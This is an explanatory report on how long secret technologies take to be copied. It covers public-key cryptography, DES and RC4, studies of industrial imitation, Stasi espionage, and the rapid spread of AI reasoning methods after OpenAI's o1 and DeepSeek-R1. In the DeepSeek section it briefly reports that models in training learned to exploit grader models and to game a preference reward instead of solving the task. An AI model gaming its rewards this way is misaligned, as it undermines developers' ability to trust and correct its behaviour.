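China also gave stealth a lower priority than ways of defeating it. The Gulf War persuaded Chinese leaders that air power was useful for more than defence, but they put most of their effort into weapons that could keep American forces at a distance. Brow describes this as a way for a technologically weaker side to beat a stronger one. Better radars and missiles could reduce the value of American stealth years before China had any of its own.

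Brow dates the end of the American advantage to 2002 because of those defences. He dates its start to the mid-1980s, based on the American intelligence assessment. He doesn't choose 1999, when a stealth aircraft was lost over Serbia, as the end because he thinks the loss of one aircraft on a predictable route proves little. He expects stealth to remain useful against weaker countries after 2002.

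The think-tank papers behind Brow's end date are weak evidence, because nobody has tested the new defences against American stealth aircraft in a war with China or Russia. He concedes that even the earlier advantage over the Soviet Union was speculative, for the same reason. China and Russia also kept developing stealth fighters long after 2002, which suggests they didn't think better defences had made the technology worthless.

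## Secret algorithms in cryptography

A cipher is much easier to copy than a jet engine. China's engineers could take a foreign engine apart and still fail to make a good one, but anyone with a cipher's full description can program it on an ordinary computer, without scarce metals or a factory. Nearly all the delay in copying a cipher therefore comes from rivals starting late or having to search for the algorithm.

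Cryptography also has cases in which outsiders didn't know there was anything to copy. In the early 1970s, closed groups in Britain and the United States made two major discoveries about ciphers and hid the fact that they had made them. Academics later found both, so these cases give some idea of how long a search takes when the searchers don't know that there is something to find. The hydrogen bomb depended on a compact idea too, but every country after the first knew that such a bomb worked.

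### Locking a message without sharing a key

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to write to each other in cipher first had to share a secret key, which somebody had to deliver. If every pair of users has its own key, 100 users need about 5,000 keys and 1,000 users need about half a million. In public-key cryptography, each user instead has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message to that user, and a private key, which only that user holds and which unlocks it.

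*The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* (Diffie, 1988) gives a small example of RSA, the best-known public-key method. Alice picks two prime numbers, 17 and 31, and publishes their product, 527, together with the number 7. To send her the number 2, Bob raises it to the 7th power, divides by 527 and sends the remainder, 128. Alice has used her two primes to calculate another number, 343. She raises 128 to the 343rd power, divides by 527 and gets a remainder of 2, Bob's message. An eavesdropper needs the primes to find 343. Factoring 527 is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product of two primes that each have hundreds of digits.

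### Found twice in seven years

James Ellis worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In the 1960s the armed forces were using a growing amount of cipher equipment, and the cost of delivering, guarding and destroying the keys kept rising, as his later colleague Clifford Cocks recalled in G-Research's *Cliff Cocks on the origins of public key cryptography* (2024). But Ellis writes in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, himself included, thought secure communication was obviously impossible without a shared secret, so nobody had a reason to look for a way to do it.

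Ellis then came across a wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories on a way to protect telephone calls. The person receiving the call adds noise to the line and can subtract it because he knows what he added. The scheme was impractical, but it disproved the obvious principle that secret communication requires a shared secret. Ellis soon proved, in a few minutes, that the same could be done in theory with written messages. The Bell report did not show him how to do it with a cipher, but it removed his reason for not trying, as knowing that a technology exists does for a rival.

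Ellis's 1970 proof relied on impossibly large tables, and for nearly four years his colleagues failed to find a practical version. Some thought the idea was crazy. In 1973 Cocks, who had just left a doctorate in number theory, heard about the problem within six weeks of joining them and solved it overnight. He said in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that he hadn't realised how many people had already tried. This may have kept him from being discouraged, although he also had the right training and heard the problem in mathematical terms.

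His colleague Malcolm Williamson soon added a different method, which in its final form lets two strangers agree on a key in public. Suppose they start from the public numbers 3 and 17. Alice secretly picks 7, raises 3 to the 7th power, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, 11. Bob secretly picks 6, does the same and sends 15. Alice then raises 15 to the 7th power, Bob raises 11 to the 6th, and each divides by 17. Both get a remainder of 8, which is their key.

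American academics found all of this without knowing about GCHQ.

| Step | GCHQ | In public | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept | Ellis, January 1970 | Whitfield Diffie, May 1975 | 5 years 4 months |
| The method using primes (RSA) | Cocks, 20 November 1973 | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| The method using powers, first version | Williamson, 21 January 1974 | Martin Hellman, May 1976 (final version) | 2 years 4 months |
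| The method using powers, final version | Williamson, 10 August 1976 | Hellman, May 1976 | None on paper, since Hellman was about 3 months earlier |

The date for RSA is that of an MIT memorandum, but Diffie puts the discovery in May. The last two rows differ because Williamson (1974), in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, described a clumsier method in which the message passes between the two parties three times. By the time he wrote up the final version, a journal had already received Diffie and Hellman's paper (1976) on it. Ellis says that Williamson thought of the final version much earlier, but gives no date.

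Another outsider, the Berkeley student Ralph Merkle, had a partial solution before Diffie. In autumn 1974 he proposed that Alice send Bob a million puzzles, each containing a key. Bob would solve one and tell her which. By Diffie's figures, this would take them a few minutes, while an eavesdropper would need about a year to find the right puzzle. Merkle's lecturer couldn't understand the proposal, and Merkle dropped the course. If his partial solution counts, the lag on the concept falls to under five years.

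Two outsiders reached the idea within a year of each other, which suggests that growing computer networks had made the problem hard to miss. GCHQ and the academics were responding to much the same need, so their independent discoveries were not pure coincidence.

The outsiders also searched faster. GCHQ took 3 years 10 months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method, while the academics took under two years to get from Diffie's idea to RSA. The MIT team needed only about six months after receiving Diffie and Hellman's paper. Cocks needed one night, so GCHQ spent most of its time waiting for the problem to reach somebody who could solve it, and a closed organisation has fewer such people. Williamson wrote in an internal paper that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" and needed help from someone who knew more number theory. Campbell points out in *Going to War over Prime Numbers* that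 an academic in Williamson's position could have asked anyone in the world.

GCHQ gained little from its lead. It shared Cocks's method with allied agencies but decided it would be too slow and expensive on the computers of the time. Cocks thinks this judgment was correct, but Campbell thinks GCHQ never understood what it had. Campbell reports that a leading American designer of equipment for verifying arms treaties first heard of digital signatures, one use of public-key methods, from *Scientific American*. By 1986 the United States had RSA in monitoring devices around a Soviet nuclear test site. According to Crypto-Gram (1998), a newsletter by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, the first military device to use public-key methods was a secure telephone of the mid-1980s.

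GCHQ published its papers in December 1997, partly because Cocks was about to give a talk and expected awkward questions. Judith Field, a historian of mathematics, objected that the papers had been retyped and nobody could check them. GCHQ later released scans of Ellis's and Cocks's papers, which closely match the retyped text, and Diffie accepts the British claim. Bobby Inman, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), claimed that his agency had discovered public-key methods even earlier, but there is no comparable evidence for this. The NSA's own *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* (2021) credits the discovery to the three British cryptographers.

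These lags run until the public found out. A Soviet agency might have made the same discovery sooner and also kept quiet.

### Sixteen years inside a published cipher

The second hidden discovery was a way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. Around 1974, a team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted for civilian use in 1977. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) revealed that he and the other designers had known about the attack and built DES to withstand it.

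DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, and in each round it combines the message with bits of the key. The combining operation, written ⊕, compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An attacker who doesn't know the key soon loses track of a single message. So he encrypts two messages, *a* and *b*, that differ in a way he has chosen. Both meet the same key bits, *k*, and the key cancels out:

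(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The attacker therefore knows how the two messages differ when they reach the next step, a set of eight lookup tables called S-boxes. Each table turns a given input difference into some output differences more often than others. For one input difference in the first table, eight of the 32 possible pairs of inputs produce the same output difference, whereas an even spread would give two. By following the most likely differences through the rounds, the attacker can predict how the two encrypted messages should differ. When a pair matches the prediction, he can work out part of the key.

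IBM's designers limited an attacker's chance of predicting how a difference would change in any one table to eight in 32, or one in four. They also arranged the cipher so that a difference would pass through many tables. After ten tables, the attacker's chance of having predicted every change correctly is at most about one in a million. To break full DES this way, he would have to get the target to encrypt about 140 trillion messages of his choosing.

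IBM published all of DES except the reasons for its design. After talks with the NSA, it decided that publishing them would reveal differential cryptanalysis and weaken the American lead in code-breaking. Outsiders first published the method in full in 1990. Sean Murphy used it against a Japanese cipher, and Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, broke DES reduced to eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer. The lag was about 16 years, or 14 if it ends when Biham and Shamir began work on the idea in 1988. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) mentions 18 years, but that is how long IBM's designers stayed silent.

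Differential cryptanalysis took much longer to rediscover than public-key cryptography because the designers of DES had made sure that the attack worked poorly against it. Lack of interest doesn't explain the delay, since many researchers tried to break DES and its S-boxes were in print. Someone who tried comparing pairs of messages might reasonably have dropped the idea. The breakthrough came from work on FEAL, a faster cipher that the Japanese telephone company NTT hadn't protected in the same way. Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break its first version in 1988, and Biham and Shamir credit FEAL with prompting their own work.

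Outsiders also had a clue in the S-boxes. They could see that IBM hadn't chosen the tables at random, and they worked out several of the design rules. Many concluded that the designers were hiding a trap door, a deliberate weakness that would let the NSA read messages. The designers were actually hiding the tables' resistance to differential cryptanalysis. Biham and Shamir found that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker, but only after they had developed that attack. The Soviet scientists who noticed a deletion in the Smyth Report could use it because they already understood reactors, whereas the researchers studying DES hadn't yet imagined the method behind the S-boxes.

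IBM's claim that it knew about differential cryptanalysis when it designed DES is believable, even though Coppersmith, like Inman, spoke up only after others had published, and was defending his own design. Anyone can check the DES tables published in 1977 against the rules he listed, and a team that didn't know about the attack is very unlikely to have met them all by chance.

### RC4 and the anonymous posting

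Everyone in the field knew that the cipher RC4 existed. Rivest designed it in 1987 for RSA Data Security, which licensed it to software makers including Apple, Lotus and Microsoft but kept the method a trade secret. In *RC4* (1994), John Gilmore recalled asking the company's president, Jim Bidzos, why he hadn't patented it, which would have meant publishing it. Bidzos called the choice not to patent a "business decision".

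In September 1994 somebody anonymously posted code for RC4 online, with a note that it was compatible with the version in RSA's own toolkits. Sterndark (1994), who reposted it, attributed it to reverse engineering. King (1994), in *RSA Data Security Says Exposed Code Poses No Threat*, wrote that someone had apparently broken a nondisclosure agreement. Either is plausible. Licensees had a working copy from which a patient programmer could recover the method, and RC4 needs only a 256-byte table and two counters. Haugh (1995) quoted on a mailing list a message from an AT&T researcher who had heard comments by Bidzos that suggested the code was genuine.

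After the posting, reading encrypted messages still required the key. Bidzos saw a benefit, since some users had suspected that RC4 contained a trap door and could now check. But RSA lost control of the method. Other companies sold products with "ARC4", short for "apparently RC4", and McLellan (2000), a long-time consultant to RSA, knew of no lawsuit against any of them. RSA patented Rivest's next cipher. McLellan believes that the leak pushed the software industry from secrecy towards patents, but his evidence is a rise in software patents during the 1990s, which had other possible causes.

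RC4's seven years of secrecy overstate how hard it was to copy. Rivals had little reason to spend weeks taking RSA's code apart when they could use a published cipher instead, as some of those who distrusted RC4 did. Once one person had reverse-engineered or leaked the algorithm, nobody else needed to repeat the work.

### Researchers, clues and insiders

| Secret | Outside researchers | Visible clues | Insiders | How it ended | Lag |
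|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key concept | A handful | None from GCHQ | A small group at GCHQ, and later allied agencies | Rediscovery | 5 years 4 months |
| RSA method | Few, but more after 1976 | None from GCHQ, though the concept was public by 1976 | The same | Rediscovery | 3 years 4 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | Few in 1974, many more by 1990 | The S-boxes, which outsiders misread | IBM's team of at least ten, some consultants and the NSA | Rediscovery | About 16 years |
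| RC4 | Many by 1994 | Working code in customers' hands | RSA's staff and an unknown number of licensees | Leak | 7 years |

The attack had the longest lag here, even though more people had the chance to find it and a larger research community should shorten a lag. The number of researchers mattered less than whether they were working on a problem that led to the answer. Everyone who ran a network needed a better way to deliver keys, but the attack was hard to find until someone published a cipher weak enough to reveal it.

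The number of insiders matters more for leaks. If each person who knows a secret has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in any year, a group of twenty has about a 27% chance of a leak over 16 years, while a group of a thousand will almost certainly have one within seven. The insiders at GCHQ and the NSA also risked prosecution. McLellan points out that whoever posted RC4 could avoid punishment by staying anonymous.

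Academics took between three and 16 years to make the secret discoveries independently. The range is almost exactly the same for the countries that copied the hydrogen bomb, all of which knew that it worked. Mathematics and bombs are too different for a fair comparison, so knowing that the bomb worked may still have saved those countries years. But hiding a discovery's existence doesn't guarantee a long lead.

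A handful of cases can't separate the effects of need, clues and numbers. The sample is also biased, because historians can count a hidden discovery only after someone reveals it. The same problem applies to undisclosed advances in AI. The table omits methods that nobody outside has found yet, which would have the longest lags. When Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether theirs was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known, he refused to say.

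## Industrial espionage and imitation measured across firms

Historians of secret technology tend to write about memorable cases, while economists have studied samples large enough to give averages. The samples cover copying across dozens of ordinary products and spying across two decades of one agency's records. Most of the products were openly on sale, so the averages describe copying by people who knew the product existed and could usually examine one.

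### Copying products that anyone could buy

In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, the economist Edwin Mansfield describes the first study to measure the cost of copying a product, which he published with Schwartz and Wagner in 1981. They collected data on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. Competitors had already brought out imitations of 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated what an imitation would require.

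On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as creating it and took about 70% as long. Both times run from the start of a firm's own applied research to its first sale. The imitator's time therefore includes search and building but not any delay before starting, so the comparison fairly tests how much faster latecomers work. The 30% of time saved is modest, given that imitators could legally buy the product and take it apart. At the average ratio, a product that took the innovator four years would take an imitator nearly three.

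Individual products varied widely around the averages. For about half of them, imitation took either less than 40% or more than 100% as long as innovation. For about one in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, often because making related products had given the innovator know-how that its patents didn't disclose.

The ratio also does not measure how much time an imitator saved by copying, since an imitator weaker in the field might have needed six years to invent on its own what took the innovator four.

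Mansfield also reports that firms and countries that adopt a new technique late then replace their old equipment faster than early adopters did, as Gerschenkron would expect. But countries that spend more on research in an industry make other countries' new products sooner, which fits Cohen and Levinthal.

### How soon rivals find out

In 1985 Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly their information reached competitors. Rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally knew the details of a new product or process, including how it worked, within about a year.

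Early warning can save an imitator more time than working faster does. Suppose a firm spends one year on research and then three on development, and an imitator would need 70% of that total, or 34 months. A competitor that learns of the project 15 months after the decision to develop, and starts immediately, finishes 13 months after the original goes on sale. One that waits for the launch finishes 34 months after it. The early warning saves 21 months, while working faster than the innovator saves 14.

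In practice the early starter would save less, because it would have no finished product to examine. It would also be taking a risk, because a rival's decision to develop a product shows only that the rival believes in it.

Engineers share some of this information to help each other. Much of what they need is too specialised to publish, and working it out alone is slow and expensive. Von Hippel (1988) points out in *The Sources of Innovation* that the people most likely to know the answer often work for competitors. Collins's laser builders also got help this way.

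Rivals may take longer to build on what they have learned. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how long ideas take to pass from one firm to another. The most common delay was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These figures include the time the later firm spent on its own work before writing it up, so they don't contradict Mansfield's figure of one year.

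### Patents, secrecy and getting there first

Patents often failed to prevent imitation. In the 1981 study, competitors copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years. The firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%. The figure was about 30% for prescription drugs, whose composition a competitor could otherwise work out cheaply, but only about 7% for electronics and machinery. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper and quicker, because the firm would have had to disclose what it was keeping secret.

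In 1994 Cohen, Nelson and Walsh surveyed 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing. Their paper *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000) reports the average share of innovations for which laboratories considered each form of protection effective.

| Protection | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Being first to market | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

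Secrecy has the clearest advantage for processes, which a firm can keep inside its factory. For products, it works about as well as being first to market, and the two are hard to separate because secrecy before launch can give a firm a head start.

These ratings are opinions, and a firm that never discovered a leak would rate secrecy too highly. Firms that rate secrecy highly may also use patents. Mansfield found that even carmakers, who said patents were essential to none of their recent inventions, patented about 60% of the patentable ones. A firm can patent a part that competitors will see anyway and keep secret how to make it cheaply.

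Competitors seem to arrive much sooner than they used to. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry*, studied 46 major new products. The average time before competitors entered an innovator's market fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Agarwal and Gort attribute much of this fall to knowledge and skilled people moving more easily between firms, and to a larger number of potential competitors.

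The early figure probably overstates how hard those products were to copy. A firm may have had no competitors for decades because few people wanted the product, and the sample of 46 products covers a century, so each period has only a few. But other evidence also suggests that technology came to spread faster. Mansfield found that in the 1960s only about 27% of the technologies that American multinationals transferred to subsidiaries in developed countries were less than five years old. From 1969 to 1978 about 75% were. These firms were sharing their technology willingly, so the change shows that technology had become easier to transfer rather than easier to steal.

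Gilli and Gilli describe the opposite trend for weapons. Both trends may be real, since a new consumer product, unlike a stealth aircraft, can use parts, machines and workers available to the whole industry.

### Crucible steel

In the 1740s Benjamin Huntsman, an English clockmaker, began melting steel in clay pots in a very hot coke furnace near Sheffield. His crucible steel was much more uniform than other steel, which made it better for springs and fine tools. The French government paid people to get British methods. The metallurgist Gabriel Jars toured British works on its behalf in the 1760s and described how Sheffield made its steel.

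French makers nevertheless had no lasting success with crucible steel until after the Napoleonic Wars, when the English steelmaker James Jackson moved to the Saint-Étienne area. That was about 70 years after Huntsman's first success and 50 after Jars's visit.

J. R. Harris, a historian of French industrial espionage in Britain, argued that much of the difficulty of copying British techniques came from working with coal. British workers had grown up with it, and knew from practice how to manage the fire and which clay would survive the heat. They could not have written most of this down, and a visitor trained in an industry that burned wood would not have known what to look for.

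The Revolution and more than twenty years of war also disrupted French industry, so the difficulty of the process can't explain all of the delay. But the French had a description of the process for half a century without being able to use it, and succeeded once a man who could already make the steel moved to France.

### The Stasi's informants

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, kept an electronic index of the scientific and technical information that its informants sent from the West. The index survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck, and lists 189,725 items received between 1968 and 1989. Each entry gives the date, the source's code name and keywords. The median informant sent four items. The most productive, code-named Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and sent 5,344.

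Factories could ask the spy service for specific technology. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena requested documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered several pieces of the technology between May and September 1988, at least a year and a half later. Obtaining the material can take up a large part of a copying lag, even for a well-organised spy service.

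Glitz and Meyersson (2017) used the index in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to test whether industries that received more stolen information caught up faster. They assigned just over half of the 2,000 most common keywords to one or more of 16 industries, which let them place 151,627 items. About two-thirds of these items concerned computers and electronics.

For each industry they measured total factor productivity, the part of output that the amount of labour and equipment doesn't explain. The gap is the logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity. In simplified form, they estimated

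change in the gap over the next three years = *ρ* × (items received in the past three years ÷ output) + controls

where output is in millions of euros. The controls allow for each side's patent applications, the size of the gap at the start, lasting differences between industries and anything that affected all industries in the same year.

In 2017, Glitz and Meyersson found *ρ* = −0.049. An industry that received 1.4 more items per million euros of output (one standard deviation) therefore closed the gap by about 7% more over three years, or 6.9 log points. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, the version published in the American Economic Review in 2020, puts this effect at 7.3 log points.

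Glitz and Meyersson's estimate of the total effect changed much more. Their 2017 estimate was that West Germany's productivity advantage at the end of the Cold War would have been about 6% larger without the spying. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary by the Barcelona School of Economics, gives 9.5%. In the published article, they calculate that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower without the spying. This means that spying raised the ratio by about 15%, the figure in the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020). The effect of each item hardly changed, so most of the difference presumably comes from how they added up the effects over two decades.

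Productivity in the average East German industry grew by about 1.5% a year. At that pace, a gain of 6% to 15% is worth roughly four to nine years of growth. This figure combines thousands of technologies and doesn't show when any of them was copied, so it isn't a copying lag. The gain was also small compared with the remaining gap, since West German industry was still almost three times as productive in 1989.

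### Did the spying cause the catching up?

The Stasi didn't choose its targets at random. The estimated benefit of its spying would be too high if it concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway, and too low if it concentrated on industries that were falling behind. A burst of West German invention would also make the benefit look smaller, because it would widen West Germany's lead while giving informants more to steal.

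Glitz and Meyersson tried two ways around this. The first uses only the information they would expect from informants already active in 1970, whose positions couldn't reflect the Stasi's later priorities. The second uses informants who stopped reporting. When a productive source retires or loses his job, his industry receives less information for reasons that probably have nothing to do with its prospects.

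| Method | Estimate of *ρ* |
|---|---|
| All information | −0.049 |
| Informants active in 1970 | −0.066 |
| Informants who stopped | −0.121 |

All three estimates indicate that spying helped, and the differences between them are not statistically significant. But both methods have weaknesses. The Stasi may have placed its 1970 informants in industries that East Germany already planned to build up over the following decades. Some later informants may have stopped informing because West Germany was guarding its fastest-moving industries more closely, which would make the third estimate too large. Glitz and Meyersson acknowledge the second problem and rely on the smallest estimate.

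They also checked whether the material the Stasi gathered appeared to help 18 other developed countries catch up with West Germany. They found no sign that it did, as expected, because those countries never saw it. This makes it less likely that the main result merely reflects ups and downs in West German industry. Dropping electronics from the sample changed *ρ* only slightly, to −0.043. Still, all the estimates come from 16 industries in one country, measured over overlapping three-year periods.

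The number of items received is a crude measure of information. From 1980 the Stasi graded much of what it received, and rated only 2.8% of the graded items "very valuable". These seem to account for most of the benefit. However, low-graded items also appear to have helped, while those with middling grades had no clear effect. Either the grades or the estimates are therefore unreliable.

The benefit also depended on how far behind an industry was. Each additional item helped about twelve times as much in the quarter of cases where East Germany was closest to West Germany as in the quarter where it was furthest behind, where the effect was indistinguishable from zero. This is some of the best evidence for absorptive capacity, because the same spy service supplied every industry. Part of the difference may be due to duplication, though. Electronics was far behind and received a great deal of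 material, so an extra document there was more likely to repeat something engineers already had.

East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. An increase of one standard deviation in information was associated with an estimated drop of about half the average number of applications. Glitz and Meyersson take this as a sign that spying crowded out East Germany's own research. That is plausible, and it fits the historian Kristie Macrakis's view that the Stasi's technical espionage ultimately failed because its secrecy stifled the openness that research needs. But patents are an imperfect measure of research, because an engineer who adapts a stolen design may do a lot of research and still have nothing new to patent.

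Spying cost little compared with its estimated benefits. The foreign intelligence service's last head put its annual operating budget in the late 1980s at about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. The published study estimates the gains at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The budget excludes what the factories spent making stolen designs work, so the true return must have been lower.

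### Soviet orders for Western technology

The Soviet Union ran a larger programme of the same kind. The 1985 CIA report *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* describes how a government commission collected requests from the arms ministries and passed them to the intelligence services. In the early 1980s the ministries made more than 3,500 requests a year, and the collectors at least partly met about a third of them. The Soviets estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter saved their aviation and radar industries about five years of development.

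The five-year estimate is higher than most historians' estimates of the time the atomic spies saved, but it is less reliable. It comes from officials who had to justify the programme, and the CIA published it while the US government was trying to tighten controls on exports to the Soviet bloc, so neither the officials nor the CIA had much reason to look for a smaller number.

The Soviet Union still needed Western technology, even though espionage saved it time on individual projects. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) notes that the Soviets had trouble using what they stole, and that their acquisitions often led to technical dead ends. A country that copies a design can end up with a working machine but no one able to design the next version, so it has to steal the next design too.

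In electronics, for example, stolen technology slowed East Germany's decline relative to the West but didn't let it catch up. By 1970 East German experts had reverse-engineered more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360, and by 1973 the Dresden company Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year. Electronics received more stolen information at the time than any other industry. Yet West Germany's productivity in electronics rose from about 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. By the 2017 estimate, it would have reached 6.6 times without the spying.

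### Losses at American firms

*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) examines 164 publicly known cases of espionage against American firms, 80% of which benefited China. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending were about 40% lower than they would otherwise have been. Failed attempts had no such effect, which suggests that the thefts caused the losses. However, the victims' losses are a poor measure of what the thieves gained.

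American exports in the affected industries also fell by about 40% over a decade, but Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China gained a larger share of the world market as a result. This result is less certain, because Chinese exports were rising even in industries where the spies had failed. Some thefts did not involve technology. A manager at the sprinkler maker Orbit Irrigation gave the company's pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor, which used it to undercut Orbit without having to copy anything.

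The losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli think this is because such industries rely on established technologies, which stay valuable for a long time. In an industry that spends heavily on research, the victim may have replaced the stolen technology before the thief can use it.

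## How quickly AI advances have been copied so far

The best-documented case of fast copying in AI involves no proven theft. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model it had trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the training method secret. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which could do much the same, and published its weights and a paper on how to train it.

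### What o1 gave away

When OpenAI announced o1, it revealed that the method worked and described the general approach. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It also said that o1's results kept improving with more of this training and more time to think. It didn't disclose how it rewarded the model or which problems it used for training. Users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the rest.

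Several laboratories had their own reasoning models within months, some using several times less computing power, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. The newsletter also includes hearsay that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement. If this is true, Anthropic had probably already been working on something similar.

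The four months between the releases of o1-preview and R1 don't exactly measure the copying lag. DeepSeek had put a preview of R1 online in November 2024, about ten weeks after o1-preview. On the other hand, OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it in September. Outsiders don't know how long OpenAI had a working method before then, so they can't say when the lag began.

### What DeepSeek had to work out

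The paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), shows how much o1's announcement left others to work out. Its main finding is that a simple reward is enough to teach a model to reason. DeepSeek gave the model mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems that a computer could check. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for setting out its reasoning in the required format, but DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning itself.

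DeepSeek had the model produce 16 answers to each question. Each answer's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards varied. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer therefore scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely.

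DeepSeek applied this to an ordinary language model without first giving it examples of reasoning to imitate. The model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The team also had to reject the plausible alternative of training a second model to grade the answers or each step of the reasoning. The team had found that in large training runs, models learn to exploit such graders instead of solving the problems.

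The first version of the model was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one line of reasoning. To fix this, the team collected thousands of readable examples, rewarded the model for keeping to one language, and added two more stages of training. In the last stage, the team waited until the final 400 of 1,700 steps to reward answers that people would prefer, because using that reward for longer encouraged the model to game it. Teams usually learn details like these through trial and error.

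DeepSeek was unusually well prepared for this work. Its researchers had published the method of comparing answers in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, and it had its own strong base model to train. The reasoning training cost only $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek's preparation fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument about prior knowledge. It also means DeepSeek might have reached R1 without o1, so we can't tell how much time OpenAI's announcement saved it.

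Later followers had a much easier task because DeepSeek had published the method behind R1. As with RC4, a single disclosure made the method available to everyone. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

### Learning from another model's answers

In January 2025 the press reported that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. People in the field call this distillation, though the term originally meant training a small model on all the probabilities that a larger one assigns to possible answers. A rival that distils a model can query it but not inspect its inner workings, and copies what the model does without learning how its developers trained it.

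DeepSeek told the referees of its paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It conceded that it had trained the base model on web pages, which would have included some AI-generated text. DeepSeek hasn't published the training data, so outsiders can't check the denial directly. Lewis Tunstall, a referee, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested that the published method was good enough without OpenAI's examples. Those attempts are better evidence than the denial, although they show only that DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's examples.

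Distillation works between models when the developer of the stronger one allows it. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1 to train smaller models. The best of these scored 72.6% on AIME, close to R1's 79.8%, but the smallest scored 28.9%.

Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that these could amount to 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text), 25 times as much as DeepSeek used for its smaller models.

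Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a follower get close to a leading model with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. The follower would probably still need its own reinforcement learning to reason well on a wide range of tasks. A leader can also limit distillation by refusing to sell access to its best model. The newsletter Interconnects argues that distillation contributed little, if anything, to Kimi K3, Moonshot's strongest open model. It infers this from the model's quality, which is weak evidence about how Moonshot trained it.

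### How far open models trail closed ones

The most regular measurements of how quickly AI developers catch up compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, and most leading closed models are American.

Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into one index. For each day, it finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available on the day being measured. The time between the two dates is the lag for that day, and Epoch AI averages the lags over the whole period.

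Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. If we ignore the uncertainty in the scores, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind, because Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to beat its score. But it came out more than eight months after GPT-5, which it outscored. Epoch's method therefore gives shorter lags than counting from the first time a closed model reached a given level.

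Allowing for uncertainty shortens the lags further. Epoch recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results, and treats an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. By this rule, the average lag from January to May 2026 was four months, but it would be six if the open model's main score had to be higher.

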